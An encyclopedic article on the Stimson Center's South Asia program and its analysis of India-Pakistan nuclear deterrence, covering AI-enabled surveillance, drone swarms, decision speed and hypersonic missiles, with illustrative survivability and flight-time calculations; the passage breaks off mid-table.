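# The Stimson Center's South Asia program on emerging technology and India-Pakistan deterrence

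## The program, its publications and the deterrence problem it studies

The Stimson Center is a think tank in Washington, D.C., that works on international security. Its South Asia program studies the risk that a crisis between India and Pakistan becomes a nuclear war, and how governments could reduce it. The two countries have fought several wars since independence in 1947. Their main dispute is over Kashmir, a Himalayan region that both claim and each governs in part. A military boundary called the Line of Control separates the two parts. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Since then, attacks that India blames on militants from Pakistan have set off several crises, including the four days of fighting in May 2025.

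Much of the program's current work covers newer military technology: armed drones, hypersonic missiles, and artificial intelligence that searches surveillance data for targets. Its authors disagree about how much these technologies change the danger, but most share a Cold War vocabulary that the program did much to bring to South Asia.

### From Cold War hotlines to Kashmir

Michael Krepon, an American arms control analyst, founded the Stimson Center in 1989 with Barry Blechman. *The Passing of Our Co-Founder, Michael Krepon* (Finlay, 2022), a letter from the center's president, describes how Krepon worked with a generation of Indian and Pakistani leaders to apply the lessons of the Cold War. In a 2014 account of its own work, the Stimson Center dates the start to 1992 and says Krepon's staff brought with them a toolbox of hotlines, agreements to prevent military accidents, and advance notice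 of exercises and missile tests. Diplomats call these confidence-building measures, agreed practices that lower the risk of misreading the other side. For example, an unannounced missile launch could be a test or the start of an attack, and a message sent days earlier removes most of the doubt.

Indians and Pakistanis did not want the toolbox at first. Many saw it as a western imposition and told the visitors that their countries would never repeat the nuclear excesses of the superpowers. They also thought the situation along the Line of Control had little in common with that of the tank armies facing each other across Germany. According to the Stimson Center, attitudes softened as fellows from both countries came to Washington and crises recurred. Krepon's former protégés at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2022) also recalled sustained efforts on these measures from well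 before the 1998 tests until long after.

The 2014 account goes further and says the center "midwifed" every measure the two governments have agreed to. That cannot be quite right, because India and Pakistan signed their agreement on advance notice of military exercises in April 1991, and their senior military officers had a hotline long before that. The center's own publications also give different starting dates. *The Stability–Instability Paradox* (Krepon and Gagné, 2001) gives 1991, while *Celebrating 30 Years of South Asia Research and Analysis* (Stimson Center, 2023) gives 1993, the year the first visiting fellows arrived.

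Krepon died in July 2022. Elizabeth Threlkeld now directs the program. She joined in 2018 after serving as a U.S. diplomat in Islamabad, Peshawar and elsewhere, according to the Stimson Center's page *Elizabeth Threlkeld*.

The 2014 account lists three supporters: the MacArthur Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the U.S. agency that maintains the American nuclear stockpile. The MacArthur Foundation's *Grant Search* records a past grant whose purposes included the program's online magazine and its first online course. Under the Stimson Center's *Funding Policy* (2024), the center refuses money from any funder who dictates findings, does no classified research, and discloses its donors every year, though its board may approve anonymous gifts. The Stimson Center's *2022 Donors and Funders* (2024) lists an amount and a program for each donor.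 Outsiders can therefore check who paid, but not easily whether a funder's interests shaped the choice of questions. That possibility is worth considering for the government money, because the program says its case studies helped two U.S. administrations write their plans for handling South Asian crises.

### What the program publishes

Readers can rely most on the papers and book chapters by staff, fellows and invited scholars. Each has a named author, and the longer ones include the evidence and reasoning behind their conclusions. In his 2004 essay on escalation, Krepon includes more than sixty footnotes, thanks outside readers for comments, and quotes at length the people he disagrees with. *Deterrence Stability and Escalation Control in South Asia* (Krepon and Thompson, 2013) includes chapters by center staff and one by George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment.

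The Stimson Center (2013) announced its online magazine, *South Asian Voices*, on September 4, 2013, as a site where young Indian and Pakistani analysts could talk to each other directly. The magazine's *10 Year Anniversary* describes its growth from an informal blog into a policy platform with more than 450 contributors. The 2020 version of its *Submission Guidelines* asks for 800 to 1,100 words, with a link for every figure and quotation. An article of that length can present an argument clearly and point to the evidence for it, but rarely has room to test it against the alternatives. Staff editors take each piece through two or three rounds of changes, usually within ten business days. The guidelines do not provide for outside referees.

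South Asian Voices pays contributors no fee, and its *About* page carries a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect those of the Stimson Center or its supporters. The disclaimer matters more here than on most opinion pages because the magazine exists to let Indians and Pakistanis argue, and it regularly prints claims that contradict each other. Attributing any of these claims to Stimson would be misleading. An article shows what one analyst thinks, and sometimes how a problem looks from Islamabad or New Delhi.

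The program also has a teaching initiative, Strategic Learning, which began in 2016. The Stimson Center's *Strategic Learning* lists five free online courses, including one on missile technology, along with recorded interviews and explainers on drones and air defense. The courses and explainers are most useful for definitions. The interviews can be more useful, since some guests have held the posts under discussion. In the Stimson Center's *Rajesh Kumar* (2026), Threlkeld interviews a retired air marshal who once commanded India's nuclear forces. Such guests are well informed, but loyalty and secrecy limit what they say.

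Many of the program's younger authors come through the visiting fellowship, which brings analysts to Washington for two months to research and publish. According to South Asian Voices, the fellowship has had more than 130 fellows from India and Pakistan since 1993. One 2026 fellow is studying how China and Pakistan are modernizing conventional military technology, and another is studying how aware the Pakistani public is of nuclear risk. The program also runs private discussions and crisis simulations, according to *South Asia*, a 2025 Stimson Center summary of its work. These may influence officials, but they produce little that outsiders can assess.

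### Two doctrines at close range

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the other side that it would lose more than it would gain. The Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis*, written by research associate Betzalel Newman in May 2025, explains that India threatens conventional military action to deter terrorist attacks it attributes to militants in Pakistan. Pakistan tries to deter that military action with both its own conventional forces and the threat of nuclear use.

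Their declared nuclear policies follow from this. India, which has the stronger conventional forces, has a policy of no first use. Its government said in January 2003 that it would use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on Indian territory or on Indian forces anywhere, and that the retaliation would be massive. It made one exception, reserving the option of nuclear retaliation for a major chemical or biological attack. Pakistani analysts tend to doubt the pledge, and India's defense minister gave them more reason to do so in 2019 when he said that future policy would depend on circumstances.

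Pakistan has made no such pledge. Its policy, called full spectrum deterrence, is to have a nuclear weapon suited to every level of Indian attack. The weapons range from missiles that can reach all of India to the Nasr, a battlefield missile that can travel about 60 to 70 kilometers. Pakistan developed the Nasr in response to an Indian plan known as Cold Start, in which the Indian army would quickly seize a strip of Pakistani territory and use it to bargain. If Pakistan could threaten only to destroy Indian cities, India might doubt that it would do so over a few kilometers of desert. A small weapon to use against advancing tanks makes the threat easier to believe.

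Pakistan's short-range Nasr missile also brings nuclear weapons close to the fighting. Krepon (2015) sketched what could follow in *The Next War or the Last War in South Asia?* After a large attack in India, Pakistan moves Nasr batteries toward the likely front as a warning. India strikes anyway, and a mushroom cloud rises over Pakistani soil, perhaps because an aircraft has hit one of the batteries. India has promised massive retaliation even for a nuclear strike on its troops inside Pakistan. Such a strike would force India to choose between inviting Pakistan to fire everything it had left and showing that the promise was empty.

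India and Pakistan would have little time to think during a missile attack. Their capitals are roughly 700 kilometers apart, and as Newman notes in the Stimson Center explainer, missiles take only minutes to cross between the two countries. Some can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and the side under attack may not know which is coming.

### The stability-instability paradox

India and Pakistan keep fighting even though both have nuclear weapons. The usual explanation is the stability-instability paradox, the idea that if nuclear weapons make all-out war unlikely, smaller attacks look safer and may become more common. Krepon's 2004 essay *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia* traces this idea to the British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart, who wrote in 1954 that the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely and so made limited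 war more likely.

Two crises show how the logic is supposed to work. In 2016, after attacks on Indian military bases at Pathankot and Uri, India sent forces across the Line of Control for what it called surgical strikes. In 2019, after an attack on Indian security forces at Pulwama, Indian aircraft bombed a target near Balakot, in undisputed Pakistani territory, and an air battle followed. India went further in 2019 than in 2016, but in both crises the two governments acted as if they could use limited force without starting a general war, and they stopped well short of one.

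Krepon separated the paradox into two predictions. The first is that nuclear weapons will raise tensions and encourage adventures at lower levels of conflict. He thought South Asia had amply demonstrated this, since Pakistan's support for militants in Kashmir had coincided with its acquisition of a covert nuclear capability. The second is that the two sides will still avoid a major war or a nuclear exchange, and he thought it was too early to judge that. His evidence for the first prediction is weaker than he made it sound. He conceded that India's troubles in Kashmir stemmed partly from poor governance and local grievances, and the two countries had fought three wars before either had a usable bomb. The crises of 2016 and 2019 are consistent with the paradox, but a bitter territorial dispute could have produced similar crises without the effect it describes.

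The second prediction divided the strategists whom Krepon surveyed into optimists and pessimists. K. Sundarji, a former Indian army chief, expected a modest arsenal on each side to make even conventional war less likely. The American scholar Devin Hagerty wrote in 1998 that no law of international relations was more ironclad than the one that nuclear states do not fight wars with each other. The following year, Pakistani troops crossed the Line of Control near Kargil, and the two armies fought for weeks in the mountains. V. R. Raghavan, an Indian general, concluded from Kargil that Pakistan had used its deterrent as cover for aggression and that any direct war was now highly likely to go nuclear. Krepon sided with the pessimists, "at least for now."

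It is also hard to say how much nuclear fear accounts for the restraint so far. Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier writing for the Arms Control Association in 2003, argued that the instability half of the paradox was evident while the stability half had "yet to mature," and that de-escalation had usually needed American help. If he is right, the ceiling on escalation depends partly on Washington's attention. Newman adds that relying on a mediator can encourage risk, because a government that expects someone to step in may feel free to go further.

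### Why a frightened side might strike first

Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side in a crisis has reason to strike first or escalate quickly. Strategic stability is crisis stability plus the absence of strong pressure to build more weapons or new types. Both depend on whether a country's nuclear forces could survive an attack. A counterforce strike aims to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before they can be used. A country that could absorb such a strike and still retaliate with nuclear weapons has a second-strike capability.

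Krepon gave an example of what can happen when a country is unsure its nuclear forces would survive an attack. Pakistan kept its missiles and aircraft mainly at a small number of fixed bases, all within quick reach of Indian forces. If Pakistani commanders feared a strike on those bases during a crisis, they could protect the missiles by moving them into the countryside and raising their alert level. But Indian intelligence would see launchers leaving their garrisons, just as they would before an attack. Indian commanders would then have a reason to hit the launchers before they disappeared, and Pakistani commanders, knowing this, would have a reason to fire while they still could, even though neither side wanted a nuclear war at the outset. The details about the forces are two decades old and both arsenals have grown since, but the same pressure can arise wherever weapons are vulnerable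 and time is short.

During the Cold War the remedy was to make the weapons very hard to destroy, above all by putting them in submarines. CISAC's *Strategic Stability during the Cold War and Beyond* (2026), an outline of a talk by the political scientist Robert Litwak, holds that once retaliation was assured, neither superpower had an incentive to strike first in a crisis. Better weapons can restore that incentive. A speaker at the American Physical Society's March meeting (2017) pointed out that improved accuracy, other things being equal, raises the chance that a first strike succeeds. Better surveillance should have a similar effect, because launchers that rely on concealment become vulnerable once they are found.

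Trager (2024) describes the paradox in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*: states with these secure forces feel safer about starting conventional wars, and so fight more of them. A technology that makes arsenals safer might therefore reduce the pressure to fire first but increase the number of crises in which that pressure could arise.

### Arguments, calculations and one short war

Writers for the program use three kinds of evidence about new weapons, each suited to different questions. The most common is an argument from what a weapon could do. The author starts with a capability, such as a drone that can follow a mobile missile launcher, and traces how it might lead a government to fire early. Krepon's story of the Nasr battery has this form. Such an argument can show how a disaster could happen and where someone might prevent it. It cannot show how likely the disaster is, and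 a determined writer can construct a similar sequence for almost any weapon. *Missing the Essence of Deterrence*, a response from the Indian defense institute IDSA to the Stimson book that contained Krepon's 2004 essay, makes this criticism and calls much of the writing in the genre "highly speculative and contrived." The criticism is reasonable, although the lack of a nuclear war so far is poor evidence against a warning about a rare event.

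Calculations of missile flight times are easier to check. Flight time is distance divided by speed, so a reader who doubts the assumed speed or flight path can substitute another and see how the answer changes. The calculations don't show whether radar would detect the missile early enough for that time to be useful, or what a prime minister or general would do with it.

The fighting of May 2025, which the political scientist Christopher Clary calls the Four-Day Conflict, is the only one of the three that shows the two governments using many of these weapons on each other. It can refute a claim that some weapon is too dangerous to use, or that its use must lead straight to nuclear war. But it is a single case, and the two sides still dispute basic facts about it. They also haven't opened their records of what their nuclear commanders saw and feared during those days, and without those records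 researchers can't tell whether good control or luck kept the conflict from going nuclear.

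## Arguments about AI surveillance, drone swarms and faster decisions

In the program's magazine, South Asian Voices, the case that AI and drones could help cause a nuclear war comes mainly from three articles. Zohaib Altaf and Nimrah Javed wrote two of them, *The Militarization of AI in South Asia* (January 2024) and *India and Pakistan's Development of Drones* (October 2024). The magazine lists both as researchers at the Center for International Strategic Studies in Pakistan-administered Kashmir. The third, *Next Generation Air Warfare in South Asia*, appeared in January 2026. Topychkanov (2020) had already collected South Asian views on the subject in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* for SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm.

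Altaf and Javed worry mostly that India will become so good at finding Pakistan's missile launchers that Pakistan will fire first for fear of losing them. The January 2026 article focuses more on speed and on automated systems that act before anyone can correct a mistake.

### How better surveillance could lead Pakistan to fire first

Pakistan carries many of its nuclear missiles on trucks, which it can move and hide. Altaf and Javed first argue that AI could take away much of this protection. Software can search data from cameras, radars, drones and satellites far faster than people can, and Altaf and Javed write that it could locate mobile launchers and predict where they will be.

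Their October article adds that a drone swarm, a group of drones that coordinate with one another during a mission, could attack several targets at once and overwhelm the air defenses around them. Those targets might include the vehicles that carry nuclear missiles. India could also use the surveillance data to aim precision missiles at the launchers. In a May 2024 article for South Asian Voices, the same two authors also discussed missiles with several independently aimed warheads, and missile defenses, which could stop some of the missiles that survived an attack.

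The last step depends on what Pakistani leaders believe. If they thought India could destroy most of the launchers, they would feel the pressure to fire early that Krepon described. Altaf and Javed call this pressure "use it or lose it." Babar and Abbasi, in *Emerging Technologies and the Threat to South Asian Security*, also worry that AI could expose hidden and mobile forces.

Altaf and Javed think India would probably send swarms against nuclear launchers only in an extreme conventional war, and that the greater danger may be how Pakistan perceives the swarms alongside India's other new weapons. They also cite the political scientists Christopher Clary and Vipin Narang, who saw signs in Indian leaders' statements and in improving missile accuracy that Indian officials might be tempted to launch a counterforce strike.

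The claim that AI can find the launchers is the weakest part of the argument. Altaf and Javed give no detection rate or test result. They rely on a list of programs, most of which have little to do with finding missiles deep inside Pakistan.

### What the two militaries have built

The January 2024 article opens with India's deployment of 140 AI-based surveillance systems in October 2023, which it places along India's northwestern border with Pakistan. Other accounts spread the 140 systems across the borders with both Pakistan and China, in which case only some of them watch Pakistan. The systems combine cameras, ground sensors, radar and drone video, and are good for spotting infiltrators and vehicles near the border. Launchers for missiles that can fly many hundreds of kilometers have no reason to go there, although launchers for the short-range Nasr do.

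The number of Indian drones also sounds more threatening than it is. Altaf and Javed write that India had acquired 2,000 to 2,500 drones by mid-2024 for $361 million to $422 million, or about $145,000 to $211,000 per drone, so most must be fairly small. India uses them for surveillance, cargo and tactical missions. The more relevant system is the drone swarm that the Indian army began to receive in February 2023 from the Indian company NewSpace Research & Technologies. It combines different types of drones, but Altaf and Javed don't give its range or any results against moving targets.

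Distance is a problem for small drones targeting mobile launchers. Suppose a drone cruises at 150 kilometers an hour toward a truck-mounted launcher 300 kilometers away (both figures are invented). The flight takes two hours, and the truck, averaging 40 kilometers an hour, could move 80 kilometers in that time. India would have to track the truck throughout the flight, or the drones would have to find it again on arrival. Larger drones that can stay in the air for a day would do better, but they are easier to shoot down. India and Pakistan have so far used only smaller drones in combat against each other. *Future Of Drone Warfare In South Asia* suggests that India's shortage of fighter aircraft could lead it to use larger ones next time, and that Pakistan might then do the same.

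India's AI effort is older than the January 2024 article suggests. Altaf and Javed date its high-level defense AI council to 2022, but *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, Sahar Khan's 2026 commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, dates both the council and the agency that runs its projects to a 2019 executive order. Khan was deputy director of Stimson's South Asia program from 2023 to 2025. Altaf and Javed put the agency's small budget at about $12 million a year. The News International's *South Asia's AI arms race* counts 61 Indian defense AI projects, 30 of them complete.

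Pakistan started with less, giving a national robotics center $1.67 million for three AI projects in 2018. Its air force then founded the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Computing, which works on recognizing threats, combining data from different sensors, and electronic warfare. Two of the articles date the center to 2020, and an April 2026 article in South Asian Voices dates it to 2022. The earlier date is more likely, since Altaf and Javed specify August and describe an electronic warfare course that began that December. Some Indian politicians suspect that the center connects Pakistan's forces to China's. The January 2026 article reports research exchanges between the two countries but no sign of shared operational systems or live data links.

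Both countries' drone programs have grown since then. India opened a drone warfare school for its border force and prepared its largest drone exercise yet, according to *India bets big on drones in push for military dominance* (Krishnan, 2025), a report for the German broadcaster DW. In February 2026 the Pakistan Air Force held an exercise that combined crewed aircraft with strike drones, loitering munitions and AI-enabled networks. The air force's fleet now includes Chinese, Turkish and Pakistani drones, according to Quwa's *Retrospective*.

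Satellites matter more to the argument than any of this because they can observe all of Pakistan. India plans to speed up the launch of 52 satellites over five years, according to the January 2026 article, and its air force wants high-altitude aircraft that can do some of the same work. Pakistan has a $406 million satellite deal with China. If India's satellites passed overhead often enough to follow a truck between hiding places, Altaf and Javed's premise would be much stronger than it was when they wrote.

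### How many launchers would survive

To see how well an attack would have to work, suppose Pakistan had 50 mobile launchers and India had the same independent chance of finding and destroying each one. This example is invented and doesn't describe either country's forces. The chance of Pakistan losing all 50 would be the chance of losing one, raised to the 50th power.

| Chance of losing each launcher | Chance of losing all 50 | Chance that two or fewer survive | Average number that survive |
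|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 0.001% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 11% | 5 |
| 95% | 8% | 54% | 2.5 |
| 99% | 61% | 99% | 0.5 |

Even with a 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher, India would have a 92 percent chance of leaving at least one able to fire. Reaching 95 percent would also be very hard, because India would have to both find and hit each launcher. If its sensors found 90 percent of the launchers and its weapons destroyed 90 percent of those, India would have an 81 percent chance of destroying each one. Nine or ten would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be about one in 38,000.

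Pakistani leaders could still become frightened well before India reached 95 percent. They would not know the true figure, and military planners tend to assume the worst about an enemy's secret abilities. A surviving launcher is also of little use if its crew can't receive orders or if missile defenses stop its one missile. At 90 percent, Pakistan would have only a one in 200 chance of losing every launcher, but an 11 percent chance of being left with two or fewer. A Pakistani general might not regard two as a deterrent, though even one would probably deter an Indian prime minister. So over a wide range, improvements in surveillance could alarm Pakistan without giving India a sensible reason to strike.

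Even if Pakistan's leaders were alarmed, using nuclear weapons first would bring on the massive retaliation that India has promised, so it makes some sense only if they are convinced that an attack is already coming. Before that point they could scatter their launchers, build more of them, or deploy decoys. Altaf and Javed don't discuss these choices. They warn that Pakistan depends on imported drones and might have to rely more on its nuclear weapons if supplies ran short in a long war. The Stimson Center's *25 Years After Kargil* is more hopeful about drones, arguing that cheap armed ones give Pakistan more conventional options against a richer opponent.

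Decoys would help a lot if India had a limited number of weapons. If 50 convincing dummies were mixed in with the 50 real launchers and India could attack only 50 targets, it would hit about 25 real launchers on average, even if it never missed. The decoys would protect none of the launchers if India could attack all 100 targets or if its software could distinguish the dummies from real launchers.

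The assumption of independence matters even more. Sensors fail together, for example when cloud covers a region or when jamming cuts a satellite link. In an extreme case, India's surveillance network would have a 95 percent chance of working perfectly and a 5 percent chance of failing completely. Each launcher would still have a 95 percent chance of being lost, as in the table, but the chance of losing all 50 would rise from 8 percent to 95 percent. Pakistan would have more reason to fear a network like this, for instance one that had broken into the radio system all Pakistani launchers used. An Indian planner would have to accept a 5 percent chance that all 50 launchers survived.

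### Machine speed and systems with two jobs

The January 2026 article is more concerned with how little time anyone will have to think than with whether India can destroy the launchers. In the traditional picture of a crisis, a government detects an attack, checks what happened and who did it, debates a response, and then acts. This follows the cycle that military officers call the OODA loop, for observe, orient, decide and act. The author fears that AI will replace it with a "Super OODA" loop, in which software pursues a set objective and people have little chance to use judgment or hold back. A single false alarm could then set off retaliation within seconds.

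Some of this is documented. Both countries are buying systems that automate the early stages of the decision loop, including Indian air defense networks that track several threats at once and share radar data with aircraft. Indian commanders also want faster decisions. In June 2025, Air Marshal Ashutosh Dixit said that whoever completed the loop fastest would win future wars.

Automated retaliation is conjecture. A false alarm could cause it only if the system that raised the alarm had authority to launch an attack on the other country. An air defense battery that fires automatically at a drone uses up a missile over its own territory, but a strike on a Pakistani air base still needs an order. None of the three articles shows that either country has linked automatic air defense to strikes on the other, or that either uses AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Sahar Khan says that AI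 is not running nuclear launch systems in South Asia, and that neither government has signaled support for letting it decide on nuclear use. The January 2026 author also concedes that governments have rarely followed the orderly sequence that AI is supposed to disrupt.

Faster analysis could give leaders more time to decide. Suppose a government has ten minutes between the first sign of an attack and its arrival, and its analysts need six minutes to work out what they are seeing. If software did that job in one minute, leaders would have nine minutes to decide instead of four. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Militarisation of AI and Evolving Nuclear Doctrines in South Asia* makes a similar case for AI in surveillance and early warning. The benefit disappears if commanders simply strike sooner, or if they trust a wrong answer because it came quickly.

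Khan's version of the speed argument depends on that second possibility. People tend to trust a machine's output, a habit known as automation bias, which is dangerous in a crisis full of jamming and deception. A radar might misclassify an object, or a false signal might look like a swarm, and an officer with seconds to respond might not question it. This seems more plausible than retaliation by machine because it requires only a tired or frightened person. Khan also connects this argument to the fear about launchers. She argues that AI can affect the nuclear command system from outside it by changing leaders' beliefs about whether their forces would survive.

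The January 2026 paper separately discusses systems used for both battlefield and nuclear purposes. A single satellite, for example, can help an army aim its artillery and help a government watch for a nuclear attack. If India jammed a Pakistani radar to protect a few aircraft on a limited raid, and Pakistan also relied on that radar to warn of missiles, Pakistani commanders might think India was blinding them before a much larger attack. The paper names no specific radar or satellite in either country that serves both purposes, so the size of the danger is hard to judge. The problem exists without AI, which makes it worse mainly by giving militaries a reason to feed all their sensors into one network.

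The April 2026 article describes a more concrete scenario, in which software might label a nuclear-capable launcher as an ordinary one because conventional rockets, artillery and missiles can look alike to sensors. If India struck the launcher, it would believe it had hit a conventional battery, while Pakistan would see an attack on its nuclear forces. The article cites the American war with Iran, in which the United States reportedly used AI to help plan strikes and hit 2,000 targets in four days. The campaign against the Islamic State took about six months to hit that many. At such a pace, even a small error rate produces many mistakes. An Indian officer has claimed 94 percent accuracy for a targeting system used in May 2025. If that means the share of targets it identified correctly, the system would misidentify 120 of 2,000.

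### China and the Indian side of the argument

Much Indian planning begins with China, though all of these arguments treat India's new technology chiefly as a problem for Pakistan. *The China-India Electronic Battleground*, a 2026 article listed on the magazine's *Artificial Intelligence* page, is about India's electronic warfare gap with China and what India could do about it. Threlkeld interviewed Rajesh Kumar for the Stimson Center about India's nuclear posture toward two nuclear-armed adversaries, China and Pakistan. Even the retired Pakistani brigadier Feroz Hassan Khan, in *Security Dilemma in South Asia*, accepts that rivalry with China drives India's military investment.

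Other Indian commentary treats drones as an advantage to manage. South Asia Monitor's *Drones Over the Subcontinent* calls for clear rules of engagement to prevent miscalculation and for more investment in AI and satellite guidance.

The emphasis on China answers the suggestion that India is building these systems to disarm Pakistan, but it does little to reassure Pakistani planners, because India can point a satellite bought to watch Tibet at Punjab on its next orbit. *Emerging Technologies and Southern Asian Nuclear Deterrence* (Akhtar and Sethi, 2024), written by a Pakistani and an Indian scholar, describes an arms race among several pairs of nuclear rivals. These linked rivalries make agreements between only two countries harder, since any limit India accepted for Pakistan's sake would also bind it against China.

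### Proposed remedies

The easiest proposals build on the hotline between the two countries' directors general of military operations. Altaf and Javed want officers to use it for drone incidents. The January 2026 author would turn it into a secure voice and data link, open around the clock and connected to air force operations rooms, so that each side could keep its aircraft away from the other's. Sahar Khan prefers a separate channel for drones. Talking over the existing line would take little effort. Sharing data is harder, because an air force that reveals its flight positions in a crisis helps its enemy target its aircraft, and an officer who suspects a trick may not believe the information he receives.

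Notification rules would require each side to tell the other about drone flights near sensitive areas. In August 2024 an Indian drone crossed the Line of Control. India said it had malfunctioned and strayed, while Pakistan said its forces had shot it down. Advance notice of the flight would have made India's claim of an accident easier to believe. But neither military will announce a spying mission, and the rules would not cover drones flown by militants or smugglers. Two months before the May 2025 fighting, Sultan (2025) warned in *Unmanned, Unchecked* that both countries' drone programs were growing without clear protocols for encounters.

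The January 2026 author also proposes that the two sides share raw spectrum logs within 12 hours of any suspected jamming or spoofing. These logs record the radio signals that a military's receivers picked up, and could show whether a radar failed because of an attack or a fault. But they would also reveal what the receivers can detect, and either side could edit them before sharing them. If the danger is retaliation within seconds, a log that arrives half a day later can't prevent it, although it might help stop a second round.

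Altaf and Javed would postpone limits on swarms and autonomous drones until trust has grown, and they admit that the military value of these weapons makes agreement difficult. Verification would also be difficult because the difference between a hundred separate drones and a swarm is largely software, which an inspector can't see from outside. Sahar Khan explains that Pakistan wants binding international limits on autonomous weapons, while India prefers voluntary norms that keep its options open.

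Human control over weapons has more support, at least in public. The January 2026 author wants a third party to verify it through escrow, in which a neutral body normally holds something both sides need to trust. The article does not specify what India and Pakistan would deposit. If they deposited software, the neutral body could not easily confirm that weapons in the field ran the same version. India has also long resisted third-party involvement in its disputes with Pakistan.

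Khan asks for less, proposing that each government declare that people will keep control of nuclear launches, and that each military require a second confirmation before its automated air defenses expand their range of targets during an unclear alert. Neither side could check whether the other followed the confirmation rule, but a military that adopted it would reduce its own risk of firing at the wrong target, whatever the other side did.

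## Calculations of what hypersonic missiles would change

A hypersonic missile travels at five times the speed of sound (Mach 5) or faster. Two writers for South Asian Voices reached nearly opposite conclusions about how such missiles would affect deterrence between India and Pakistan, and part of their disagreement is about flight times.

### Two types of missile and a loose definition

Speed alone is a poor definition of a hypersonic missile because many ordinary ballistic missiles meet it. Hamdan Khan (2025) points out in *Deciphering Strategic Stability in the Age of Speed* that ballistic missiles with ranges above 300 kilometers are hypersonic when their motors burn out. They then follow a largely predictable arc, mostly above the atmosphere. The newer missiles called hypersonic can keep maneuvering at these speeds inside the atmosphere. Khan works at the Strategic Vision Institute,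 a Pakistani think tank, and is not part of the Stimson program.

A boost-glide vehicle starts on top of a rocket. It re-enters the atmosphere early, levels off, and glides without power for hundreds of kilometers, usually below an altitude of 50 kilometers, before diving at its target. Air resistance slows it throughout the glide, and every sideways turn slows it further.

A hypersonic cruise missile uses a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in air moving through it at supersonic speed. The air spends less than a millisecond in the combustion chamber, and in that time the fuel must mix with it, ignite and burn. The engine works only above about Mach 4, so a rocket has to accelerate the missile first. Ordinary jet fuel limits the missile to about Mach 7.

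Some ballistic missiles also have warheads that maneuver on the way down. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment told Hamdan Khan that plain ballistic missiles, missiles with maneuvering warheads and boost-glide vehicles form a single spectrum with no standard dividing line. Governments therefore have wide discretion over which missiles they call hypersonic.

### What India and Pakistan have tested

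India's Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO) began its hypersonic work with scramjets. In June 2019, a rocket failed to lift DRDO's test vehicle high enough for the engine to operate. In September 2020, DRDO reported more than 20 seconds of flight at Mach 6, enough to cover about 36 kilometers at the test altitude. A third flight, in January 2023, apparently failed.

DRDO has since run its engines for much longer on the ground. A full-size combustor burned for 700 seconds in January 2026 and for more than 1,200 seconds in May, according to Business Standard's *Twenty minutes that matter* (2026). Duvvuri Subrahmanyam, an aerospace engineer at the Indian Institute of Science, told the magazine that one or two good flights provide more valuable data than many ground tests. Hamdan Khan thinks an operational scramjet missile could be well over a decade away.

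India's rocket-boosted missile is further along. DRDO flew it on November 16, 2024, and paraded it in January 2026 as the LR-AShM, an anti-ship missile for the navy's coastal batteries with a range of 1,500 kilometers. Naval News' *India showcases first Hypersonic Anti-Ship Missile System in national parade* (2026) reprints the official description, which calls it a glide missile that starts at Mach 10 and averages Mach 5. TWZ's *India's New Hypersonic Anti-Ship Missile Shown Off During Military Parade* (2026) questions whether it is a glide missile, because it lacks the wedge shape typical of a glide vehicle and may be closer to a maneuvering ballistic missile.

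DRDO had tested the missile again by early May 2026. The Week's *Signaling major leap In India's strike power, DRDO quietly tests Mach 10* (2026) reports that the ruling party's social media account announced the test, while the defense ministry gave no details. In June 2025, DRDO's chief had expected two to three more years of trials before the missile entered service.

In January 2024, Pakistan's air force announced a "hypersonic-capable" missile (Ansari, *Pakistan's Air Force says it has a hypersonic-capable missile*, 2024). It was apparently the Chinese-made CM-400AKG, which appears in the air force's video, according to the Washington think tank CSIS's *What Does India's Hypersonic Missile Test Mean?* On October 13, 2026, the Pakistan Army tested the Fatah-2 ER. Radio Pakistan's *Pakistan Army test-fires Hypersonic Fatah-2 ER Ballistic Missile* (2026) labels it hypersonic. The military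 stressed the missile's maneuverability, according to Dunya News' *Pakistan tests extended-range Fatah-2 hypersonic missile* (2026), but outsiders can't tell how it differs from other guided ballistic missiles without knowing how far and how sharply it can turn. The Fatah-3 cruise missile that Pakistan tested in November is supersonic, a slower class, according to Voice of Vienna's *Pakistan Tests New Supersonic Cruise Missile in Defence Milestone* (2026).

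### Two articles, five years apart

Samran Ali argued in South Asian Voices in September 2019 that hypersonic missiles, together with better surveillance, missile defense and nuclear submarines, could tempt India to destroy Pakistan's nuclear forces in a first strike. Pakistan might then launch early in a crisis for fear of losing those forces. The missiles strike so hard that India might not need nuclear warheads, and Pakistan could not tell before impact whether an incoming missile carried one.

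Ali Mustafa called hypersonic missiles overhyped in a January 2025 article for South Asian Voices, in effect replying to this argument without naming its source. Mustafa argues that India's existing missiles could do the same job for less, because they already reach Pakistan within minutes and Pakistan has too little missile defense to require an expensive way around it. Mustafa thinks maneuverable missiles might justify their cost against China, which has several layers of missile defense.

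Mustafa thought the missile India tested in November 2024 was probably a scramjet cruise missile, but the later official description contradicts this. This doesn't affect his flight times, which he based on other missiles.

### How many minutes India would save

In tests, India's supersonic BrahMos cruise missile covered 290 kilometers in 290 seconds, or one kilometer per second. India plans a hypersonic successor, BrahMos-II, which the head of the company that makes BrahMos has said will resemble Russia's Zircon. In one test, the Zircon covered 479.5 kilometers in about 4.5 minutes, an average of 1.78 kilometers per second. At that speed, a missile would cover 290 kilometers in about 163 seconds, roughly two minutes less than the BrahMos took.

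The table repeats the calculation for two Indian ballistic missiles, Prithvi-II and Agni-I. The last column uses a report in The Week (2026) that the LR-AShM covers 1,500 kilometers in 15 minutes.

| Distance | Existing missile | Time now | At Zircon's speed | At LR-AShM's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 290 km | BrahMos | 4.8 min | 2.7 min (44% less) | 2.9 min (40% less) |
| 350 km | Prithvi-II | 5 to 8 min | 3.3 min (34% to 59% less) | 3.5 min (30% to 56% less) |
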